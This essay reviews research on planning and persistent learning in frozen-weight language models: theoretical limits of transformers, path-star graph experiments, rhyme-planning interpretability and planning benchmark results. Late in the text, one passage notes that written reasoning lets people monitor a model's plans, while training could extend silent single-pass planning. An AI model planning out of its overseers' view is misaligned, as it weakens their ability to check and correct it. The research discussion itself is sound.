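# Planning and persistent learning in language models with frozen weights: limits of the model or of its deployment?

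## What stays fixed when a language model is deployed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it by running it on a very large body of writing, comparing its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusting the numbers inside the network, called weights, until the predictions improve. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers then deploy the model, which means they make it available for people to use. After deployment, the weights of most commercial models stay the same until the next version comes out. A model whose weights stay fixed in this way is called a frozen model.

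Researchers have argued since at least 2023 that such models lack two abilities, planning and persistent learning. Planning is working out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and persistent learning is a lasting gain from experience after deployment. They are separate abilities because persistent learning requires a lasting change, while planning requires no change in the planner. A chess player, for example, can find a mate in three and later forget it.

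### How a deployed model produces text

A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then processes the whole list of tokens through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own share of the weights and passes the result to the next, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The program around the model then draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts another forward pass on the longer text. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred passes, all through the same layers and weights.

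The text that goes into a pass is the context, and the most text that a model can take into account at once is its context window. The context holds the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, any instructions that the developer placed ahead of the conversation, and whatever documents or search results have come in along the way. Each new token x is a draw from

P(x | weights, context)

that is, from the probabilities of the possible next tokens, given the weights and the context. Over a longer reply the probabilities multiply, and every token joins the context of the tokens after it. With W for the weights and c for the context at the start:

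P(x1, x2, x3 | W, c) = P(x1 | W, c) × P(x2 | W, c + x1) × P(x3 | W, c + x1 + x2)

Apart from random sampling, W and c fully determine the output. The forward pass reads the weights but doesn't change them. Most systems store intermediate results from earlier passes to save time, but those results are computed from the same weights and text, so they add no information.

Suppose a baker tells a language model that a dozen means thirteen in her shop and asks how many rolls are in four dozen. The model answers 52. She then asks for the price at 50 cents apiece. The context now holds her rule, her first question, the answer 52 and the new question, and the model answers 26 euros. In her third message she asks for an invoice, which the model gets right because its input again includes everything written so far. The context c grew throughout the chat, while the weights W stayed the same.

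The next morning she opens a new chat and asks only the question about four dozen. The day before, P("52" | W, rule + question) was close to 1, but P("52" | W, question) is close to 0, so the model replies 48. The rule was only in the first chat's context and was never stored in W.

A session runs from the start of a chat to its end. What happens to the context afterwards depends on the harness, the program around the model that feeds it text, runs its tools, stores any notes and controls when it runs again. A different harness could have saved the baker's rule in a file and pasted it above the next morning's question, and the same weights would then have produced 52. Material can also drop out before a session ends, because the harness has to cut or summarise part of any conversation that outgrows the context window. Deployment means everything about how a model runs apart from its weights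 and its architecture, the layout of the network. It includes all of the above, along with limits on computing time and the policy on when, if ever, the weights change.

### What counts as a plan

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is taken, and effects, the changes it makes to the state. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action. A simple program can check this by simulating the actions in order.

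Take three blocks. A and B stand on a table, and C sits on top of A. The only action is to move a block with nothing on it, either to the table or onto another block with nothing on it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The problem is small, but starting with either half of the goal can lead to a mistake. Putting B on C first builds a tower with A at the bottom, which then has to be taken apart. If the solver instead clears C away and puts A on B, A has to come off again before B can move. A series of individually sensible steps can fail because whether a move is good depends on later moves.

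Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define planning in almost the same terms, as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. One of their sample problems is to plan a fourteen-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to sixteen days, so each of the two flight days must count for two cities. London must come second because of the flights, and Bucharest must come last because of the meeting. The only solution is therefore Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

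The definition does not specify how the sequence is produced. A model could output it directly, write several pages of reasoning first, or make proposals that an outside program checks. The sequence also does not have to be the shortest possible. Nine moves that end in the right tower are as valid as three, so a test that accepts only the shortest plan is harder than the definition requires.

### Two kinds of lasting learning

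The baker's problem has two different remedies, though they look the same to her. In the first, the harness saves her rule and supplies it again with the next morning's question, so the model draws its reply from P(x | W, saved rule + question). This is system-level learning, because the gain belongs to the model and its harness together. In the second, someone trains the model further on the conversation, changing W into new weights W′, until P("52" | W′, question) is high even without any saved notes. This is weight-level learning.

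Researchers use "continual learning" for both. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), traces how the term broadened. In the classical setting, a network trains on one task after another, and the main danger is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as the network learns new ones. The survey identifies three assumptions behind that work: learning happens in a dedicated training stage before deployment, the weights store the result, and the updates come from gradient-based optimisation, the standard method of reducing error through many small corrections. Newer systems drop one or more of these assumptions. Some accumulate notes, libraries of reusable skills or revised rules of interaction, all in the harness, and the survey counts this as continual learning too. Two researchers can therefore agree on the facts while one writes that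 language models cannot learn continually and the other writes that they already do.

In the survey, persistence is still a condition for learning after deployment. Searching through many candidate answers, or sampling several and taking the most common, can improve the reply to a single question but usually leaves the system unchanged. The baker's second and third replies also fall short because they show in-context learning, an improvement that depends on text in the context window and ends when that text is removed.

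Learning from an experience is also different from storing it. *Continual Learning*, a blog essay written in response to the AGI paper, argues that even a model with full command of an external memory would not yet be a continual learner, because it would also have to refine its internal representations, generalise across tasks and adapt to a changing world. The argument has some merit, since a saved note can supply the size of a dozen but does not improve the quality of the hundredth invoice. But requiring the refined representations to be *internal* settles the question by definition. If a notebook of general lessons made a frozen model better at jobs it had never met, that would also be a lasting gain from experience, stored outside the model.

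### The two charges

Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research discussed GPT-4 on the lab's podcast, *AI Frontiers*, in March 2023, the month OpenAI announced the model. He and his colleagues had tested an early version at length and had just reported in a paper that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. His list of the model's gaps carries some weight because he was enthusiastic about it.

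Bubeck described a small experiment on planning in which GPT-4 is given the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and asked to change one digit so that the result changes in a prescribed way. To raise the result by 27, for instance, it has to change 21 to 22, which it could find by trying the digits in turn and checking the effect of each change. By Bubeck's account, GPT-4 instead named a digit more or less at random and then produced justifications for it. The formula above shows how that can happen. Once the model has written the wrong digit, that digit is part of the context, and every later token is sampled from a distribution that depends on it.

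Bubeck named two more gaps between GPT-4 and full general intelligence. The model started every session with no memory of earlier ones, and users could not easily teach it new concepts. He also explained why exams had not revealed the first gap. GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for software engineers, but companies design such interviews for people, so they do not test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow.

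The criticism that language models cannot plan has become outdated faster than the other criticisms. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models in ten areas of cognition worth ten points each, and planning accounts for one point. To earn it, a model must solve at least 90 per cent of the problems in each of two collections, one of them made up of block-stacking tasks.

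| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (out of 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Long-term memory storage (out of 10) | 0 | 0 |
| All ten areas (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) note in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that storage is the only area in which both models score zero. Khoja also co-wrote the paper with Hendrycks and colleagues. Neither model is current any more, but their website for that paper still listed only these two in August 2026. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recombines the same scores, without new tests, using averages that stop a strong area from making up for a weak one. The zero for storage then counts for more.

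The test conditions largely produce the zero. The examiner presents a phone number, a short story or an invented cipher, lets 48 hours' worth of other experience go by, and then tests whether the model remembers it in a new session with external tools switched off. If a frozen model carries nothing over, its W and c at that point are exactly what they would have been without the lesson, so it can do no better than guess. The result reflects how GPT-4 and GPT-5 are run, and a far better model run in the same way would have got the same score.

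The score also depends on what counts as an external tool. The paper's example is internet search. On a strict reading, the rule also excludes notes that a harness saves, so the score measures only weight-level learning. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reason for being strict. They call the use of very long contexts in place of memory a "capability contortion", an expensive workaround that they think fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. But a test that switches such aids off cannot show whether they fail on those tasks.

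### Three places where a limit could lie

When a deployed model fails to plan or to retain something, the cause may be its architecture, its trained weights, or the way it is deployed.

The architecture limits what a network can do, whatever its weights. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass on a given text, so if a problem needs more than that before the first token of the answer, training cannot make the network able to solve it. Bubeck's sum has six digits, each with up to nine possible replacements, so there are up to 54 candidates to try.

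Training determines which of the possible settings the model has. In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck described two networks meant to solve systems of linear equations. One was trained only on equations, the other on equations and all of Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, as in its training examples, but failed with four or five, while the second could solve those too. He gave no figures, but the difference he described was in the training data, and someone who had seen only the first network might well have blamed its design.

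Running the same model differently can remove a limit that comes from its deployment. In a sample task from Hendrycks and colleagues, a user mentions that he now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155, and a request for his body mass index a week later tests whether the model uses the new figure. A harness that saves one line of text and supplies it with the request can let the same network, with the same weights, pass a test it would otherwise fail.

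Most real failures fit more than one of these descriptions. GPT-4 may have missed the right digit because the trials did not fit into a forward pass, because its training had not led it to write them out before answering, or because the system around it did not check the answer and send it back. The cause of the baker's lost rule is just as ambiguous. A forward pass cannot change the weights, but the network's design would allow a provider to train it every night on the previous day's conversations.

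The people who raised the charges differ on where the remedy lies. Bubeck thought that next-word prediction might be a perfectly good way to train a model, and that the problem was in generation, where planning and correcting mistakes required "a slightly different system". For memory, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that continually adjusts weights, such as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose main weights stay fixed. Khoja and Hiscott expect lasting memory to require a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, but probably not a new paradigm.

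## Planning within a single pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Each layer of a transformer processes every token in the context at the same time, using information from other tokens, but it needs the results of the layer before it. A network with 80 layers therefore performs 80 steps in sequence, whether the context holds a greeting or a timetable with forty constraints. A longer text increases the work in each step but not the number of steps.

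For planning, the number of sequential steps matters more than the total amount of computation. Bubeck's sum is an easier case because its 54 candidate changes can be tried independently, so a large network could in principle test them all in parallel. The moves of a plan depend on one another, as in the three-block problem, so they have to be worked out in sequence, and a single pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps.

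### A bound on what one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a formal version of this intuition in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in ones and zeros and output a one or a zero. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate for "at most three" outputs 0 on the input 110011, which contains four ones. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output.

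TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input gets. Each gate in these circuits counts its active inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. A longer input may therefore require more gates, but not more sequential steps. For example, a circuit can check whether a motion has a majority in one step, however many votes are cast.

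The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens. That is enough to store the position of any token, but not to pack the whole text into one number. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass, so those computations lie in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than any practical system uses. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers that answer without intermediate text place them inside TC⁰.

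Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that such a transformer cannot solve perfectly, including systems of linear equations, the satisfiability of logical formulas, and planning in its general form. Most of the results on their list depend on unproven but widely held conjectures that TC0 is smaller than other complexity classes, but they state the planning result without that condition. So no choice of weights lets such a transformer solve every planning problem of every size in one pass.

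The bound concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a given network may still solve every planning problem up to some size, which the theorem does not specify. It also concerns exact answers on all inputs, but a model can fail on some and still be a useful planner. Many kinds of planning are also easier than the general problem. When rearranging stacks of blocks, for example, a solver can always put every block on the table and build the towers from the bottom up, which wastes moves but takes no search. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their proof no longer applies once a model can read its own output.

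### What intermediate tokens add

Each token that a deployed model writes joins its context, so the output of one pass through the network becomes input to the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the network's depth limits the number of serial steps in a direct answer, while T intermediate tokens raise that number to about T. The paper proves that, with these tokens, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

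One of its examples is equivalent to finding the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements given in the text. Computer scientists widely conjecture that this problem is outside TC0, in which case one pass would not be enough for lists of every length. A model that writes down the current order after each rearrangement only has to apply the next one to the last order it wrote.

The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the following levels in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Some of these again assume standard conjectures.

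| Intermediate tokens for an input of n tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little more: at most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the text, such as following the cups |
| About n² | Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
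| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

For an input of a thousand tokens, log n is about ten, so ten tokens of notes would hardly help, while a thousand would make a clear difference. Computer scientists believe that the general planning problem lies outside P, so even the last row would not cover all of planning. Some planning problems would need reasoning text that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

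These results show that suitable weights exist for somewhat idealised transformers, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubt that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would be practical. The architecture fixes the depth, but how much this restricts a deployed model depends on how much text the harness lets the model write before answering. A developer can also add steps without adding text, for example by using a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can match the deterministic computations of written reasoning in the same number of iterations.

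### The path-star graph

A network may be deep enough for a problem and still fail to learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a very simple planning problem to show this. Several arms of equal length leave a central node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. With three arms around node 5, the graph could look like this:

- 5 → 12 → 7 → 20
- 5 → 3 → 9 → 14
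- 5 → 8 → 4 → 31

The model receives the nine arrows in random order, along with the start 5 and the goal 14, and has to output the path 5, 3, 9, 14. At node 5 it has three options, and nothing near that node shows which one leads to 14. Working backward from 14 is easy, because only one arrow leads into 14, from 9, and only one leads into 9, from 3.

Standard training makes this easy solution hard to find. In a procedure called teacher forcing, the network is given the correct path so far and has to predict the next node. To predict 9, it is given "5, 3" and only needs to find the arrow that starts at 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the one right after the start. Once the network has learned it, predicting the other nodes no longer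 changes the weights, so the network has to learn the whole backward trace from predicting the 3 alone.

It is a poor training signal because it gives no credit for a partly correct method. Finding the 3 takes a chain of lookups, and if one of them is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 combinations, of which perhaps one works. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracks what the network learns during training. The network first learns to predict the start and the goal, then the nodes that the cheat covers. It gets better at predicting the node after the start on the training graphs, which it memorises, but stays at chance on new ones.

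Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, and also trained the older pretrained model GPT-2 large and the recurrent network Mamba. Each learned to reproduce the paths in its 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d arms, they got about 1/d of the paths right, or half with two arms and a fifth with five. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

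The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards. This confirms that the order was the obstacle, but it doesn't show whether a single pass is deep enough for the original task, since a reversed path needs only one lookup per token. Another of their experiments, "teacherless" training, is more informative about depth. It replaces the correct path so far with meaningless placeholders, so the network has to work out all the nodes, including the one after the start, from the graph alone. On most graphs, the models could not even fit the training examples this way. On some of the easier ones they did, and they also solved new graphs. In those cases a single pass was deep enough, and only the original training objective had prevented the models from learning the task.

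The paper stresses that this failure differs from errors that accumulate over a long output, because the mistake comes at the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program around the model could recover a plan from it. That is too strong for this graph, since a harness that rejects every path with the wrong endpoint and queries the model again would succeed after about d attempts on average. However, it would be guessing, and ten such choices in a row with five options each would give almost ten million combinations.

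### Other training objectives

If next-token training causes the failure, a different objective should fix it. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict several upcoming tokens at once from each position. With half a million training examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent on graphs with two arms of five nodes. The trained models still generated one token at a time, so they differed from models trained on next-token prediction only in their weights.

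In a simplified two-layer network, they could trace the reason. The extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches it to pick out the goal. The second layer then finds the node that points to the goal, so the network reasons backwards. They also tested binary trees, in which every node branches and the Clever Hans cheat does not work. On these, next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token training remained ahead in most settings. The gain depends on the task. With seven predicted tokens, accuracy rose from 10 to 87 per cent on the logic puzzle 3-SAT, but only from 60 to 65 per cent on Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target.

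Other experiments qualify this result. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five arms of length five. The only objective that reached perfect accuracy on these graphs was predicting the order of the coming tokens instead of their exact positions. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports success on several graph shapes after adding special tokens to the training text to predict further ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token objectives made models markedly worse at predicting the next token.

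Diffusion language models avoid the fixed order. They start with a masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order, so they can begin next to the goal. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), these models were nearly perfect with five arms, where the ordinary model did no better than chance. But training was unstable across eight runs that differed only in their random seed, because the model gets a reliable learning signal only when it fills in the path in reverse order. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) keeps the usual order but has the network process several hidden steps before it produces a token, which raised accuracy on standard Sudoku grids from 15 to 35 per cent. This method also adds computation, so the gain may not come from the training objective alone.

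### Signs of looking ahead in trained models

Some large models, which learn from ordinary text as well as puzzles, also look ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a recognisable concept. This suggests that the model was considering possible rhymes in advance, rather than choosing one sensible word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

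They then tested whether the features had any effect by changing them. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model preferred "habit" as the last word and also changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the next line ended with the injected word. For instance, one line about boxes of books now ended with shelves that were "vibrant and green". Such changes at other tokens in the couplet had no effect on the last word.

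The 70 per cent measures how often the model followed a plan imposed on it, not how often it plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise.

Without these interventions, a feature for a later word would be weak evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably decode the later numbers from the model's internal state, yet the task requires no planning. They therefore count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes both the later word and earlier words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places in the network where an observer can decode the coming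 rhyme from places where swapping in the internal state from another poem changes the output to that poem's rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen applied their criterion to Qwen-3, a family of open models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter version got more than 80 per cent of such cases right, while the two smallest versions always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them where a model had failed made it much more likely. The evidence from couplets was weaker. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often chose it early, but the rhyme had little influence on the words before it.

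*What's the plan?* (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B can be pushed towards a different rhyme at the line break, as Claude could, but that Llama 3.1 8B cannot. Both are open transformer models of similar size, so the difference probably comes from their training or details of their design, not from a general limit on what a model can do in one pass.

### How many steps ahead

Planning a rhyme eight words ahead need not take eight dependent steps. Picking "rabbit" and writing towards it takes two decisions, however long the line, and the pass for each new word can use what earlier passes computed at the line break. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured the number of dependent steps directly. They used path-star graphs again but asked the model only for the node after the start, without letting it write out any reasoning first. Since the rest of the path was not part of the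 answer, the model could not use the Clever Hans cheat, but a partly correct method still earned no credit.

| Model | Preparation | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Further training on the task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), reasoning switched off | Worked examples in the context | 7 |

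The small transformer succeeded at three steps, so the failure reported in 2024 is not total. The scale is also generous, since a model passes a level if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms. However, Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 further, so its seven steps are a lower bound. GPT-4o is enormously larger than the model in the first row but managed only two more steps.

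Most of this ceiling comes from training. Adding layers to the small transformer did not help. Large models trained directly on graphs with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models that had learned on shorter graphs could handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps in a single pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. A network can evidently carry out longer searches than it learns when the only feedback is whether its final answer was right. But execution is also limited. On graphs longer than those they had trained on, the models often named a node on the correct arm but not the one next to the start, as if the backward trace had stopped too soon.

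When the models could write out the trace before answering, they solved graphs of twenty steps, the longest Xu and colleagues tried, after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage for safety, because a model that has to write down its longer plans leaves text that people can monitor. But their evidence comes from a single artificial task, and the training on mixed lengths suggests that developers could extend silent planning if they tried.

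## Planning by written reasoning: results on formal problems

Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the leading developers have sold models that write out their steps unasked, often for thousands of tokens before the answer. They train this behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program scores the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to grade the individual steps. If attempts in which the model rereads its work succeed more often, rereading becomes more common.

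Planning suits this kind of training because a simulator can score any plan. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), for example, uses a solver's feedback to train models on standard planning problems.

In the earlier three-block problem, C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C. A model might begin its reasoning with "move B onto C". It then writes out the new state, in which C and B are both on top of A. Next it writes that this does not work and that C should go to the table first. The model proposes, checks and abandons the step by ordinary next-token prediction, with its weights W unchanged. The failed attempt is now part of its context, so it draws its next tokens from P(x | W, c + failed attempt), which makes "move C to the table" far more likely than P(x | W, c) did.

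GPT-4 also had its wrong digit in context when it justified that digit, but its training had not made it likely to check what it had written. Telling such models to reason step by step was not enough. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models had trouble correcting their own plans and gained little from written reasoning. So the tendency to check comes from training, but whoever deploys the model determines how long it can keep checking by setting the token limit.

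### PlanBench and "LLMs can't plan"

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University published PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models, in 2023. Its best-known part is a set of 600 problems from Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain. The problems are small, with at most five blocks each, and none needs more than 16 actions. The underlying tasks are written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which one file describes the possible actions and their preconditions and effects, and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

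Language models did badly on PlanBench, and its creators concluded that the models retrieve approximate matches from their training text instead of simulating how actions change a state. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a model could suggest ideas to a planning system but could not produce correct plans by itself.

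Their strongest evidence came from renaming the actions and conditions in Blocksworld. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack". The action requires a clear block, on the table, and an empty hand, and these three conditions become "province", "planet" and "harmony". Holding the block, which is the result, becomes "pain". Apart from the names, every rule and every shortest plan stays the same, so renaming makes no difference to a program that works from the rules, but it should stop a model that relies on remembered Blocksworld solutions.

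*EvoPlan* (2026) reports the typical pattern in two models that were not trained in long reasoning. On a set of Blocksworld problems with the usual names, GPT-4o solved 34 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 18 per cent. When the names were replaced with misleading English words or random strings, neither model solved more than 1 per cent.

Kambhampati's group then tested o1-preview in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). The model solved 587 of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, or 97.8 per cent, a result that *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) uses as its baseline. It solved 52.8 per cent of the renamed problems in Mystery Blocksworld. It could not have solved that many by retrieval alone, but if it had worked only from the rules, the renaming would not have lowered its score by 45 percentage points.

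### What renaming measures

If a model solves fewer problems after the names in them are changed, the names matter, but memory of old solutions is only one possible reason. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. It attempted every problem, and the additional failures came from badly formed actions and from actions whose preconditions did not hold. The problems were otherwise identical, so the new names must have caused the drop. But the sample is small, the model dates from 2024, and it could write only 2,048 tokens, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

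Ordinary names also help because they are informative. "Unstack" roughly describes the action, while "feast", its name in the Mystery version, suggests something else. In *EvoPlan*, an outside program checked the plans of the open model gpt-oss-120b and returned the errors. The model solved all the problems with random strings for names but only 76.7 per cent of those with misleading words. Both versions remove the familiar vocabulary, so a loss of recall alone cannot explain the difference.

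The misleading words also make reasoning longer. Another model in the same tests, Qwen3-32B, needed a higher limit on reasoning tokens per call before it did well on the Mystery version. An evaluator who had kept the lower limit could have blamed the model's planning ability for failures caused by the limit.

### 360 new tasks

PlanBench is old and its problems are short, so a model that scores well may have seen similar problems before, and may still fail on larger ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) addresses both limitations by testing models on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than a thousand actions. The study now includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

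Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools and one attempt per task. VAL, a standard validation program, simulated each plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, three classical planners, which are programs that search systematically through possible actions, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for plans of any length, did best of the three.

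| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors by lift | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
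| Rovers: collect and transmit planetary data | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20, but it solved none after renaming. GPT-5 came out four months later and solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning probably caused the improvement, though OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

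Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to establish that it is the better planner, especially with one attempt per task. The other two classical planners were also stronger in some domains. The best classical results in each domain add up to 253 tasks, so running all three planners on every task would have solved at least that many. The more remarkable result is that a general-purpose text model comes close to programs built only for planning.

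The models' results varied by domain. They did best where the same few actions recur in a regular pattern, as in Spanner and Childsnack. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks, while LAMA, an older classical planner, solved 34. Sokoban is hard for both language models and classical planners. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one push into a corner can make the goal impossible, and no simple rule prevents this in every layout. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 Sokoban tasks and Gemini solved 15.

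Blocksworld does have such a recipe, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed it by first taking every block down to the table. Floortile is a better test of looking ahead, because a robot cannot move over a tile it has painted, so it can block its own way. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 Floortile tasks, more than any classical planner, but only 18 when the names changed.

### Recognising a domain in disguise

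Corrêa and colleagues made the renamed versions by replacing all names with random strings. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by about 6 per cent, GPT-5's by 26 per cent and that of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, by 41 per cent (from 157 to 93). Gemini also wrote much more reasoning text than on the standard tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Even after renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure in its reasoning. It never named Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Its score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success had depended on recognition, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise.

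This comparison depends on the reasoning text being complete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's public interface returns only a high-level summary of a Gemini model's reasoning, so the model may have recognised more domains than the summaries mention. Even if it recognises Sokoban and recalls general advice about such puzzles, it still has to work out the moves for a newly generated layout.

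### Towers hundreds of blocks high

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked more closely at how Gemini 3 Pro finds its plans. In one of their easier problems, there are fifty blocks in six towers, and the goal is to get block b3 onto block b16. The input lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model has to work out which blocks are above these two. According to the summary of its reasoning, it traced the tower upwards from b3 and found seven blocks, then did the same for b16 and found three. Clearing away each of the ten blocks takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down, and moving b3 onto b16 takes two more. Gemini's plan had 22 actions, the fewest possible.

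This is the path-star problem in another form, with the table as the central node and each tower as an arm. Without written reasoning, the best model in the previous section managed seven steps on such graphs. Gemini 3 Pro solved one tower problem that takes 619 actions. It was also tested on a series of 33 problems in which the towers grew taller and more numerous, and the goals grew with them. It solved 16, all with the shortest possible plan, and nearly all of these needed fewer than 500 actions. It solved 14 when Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph.

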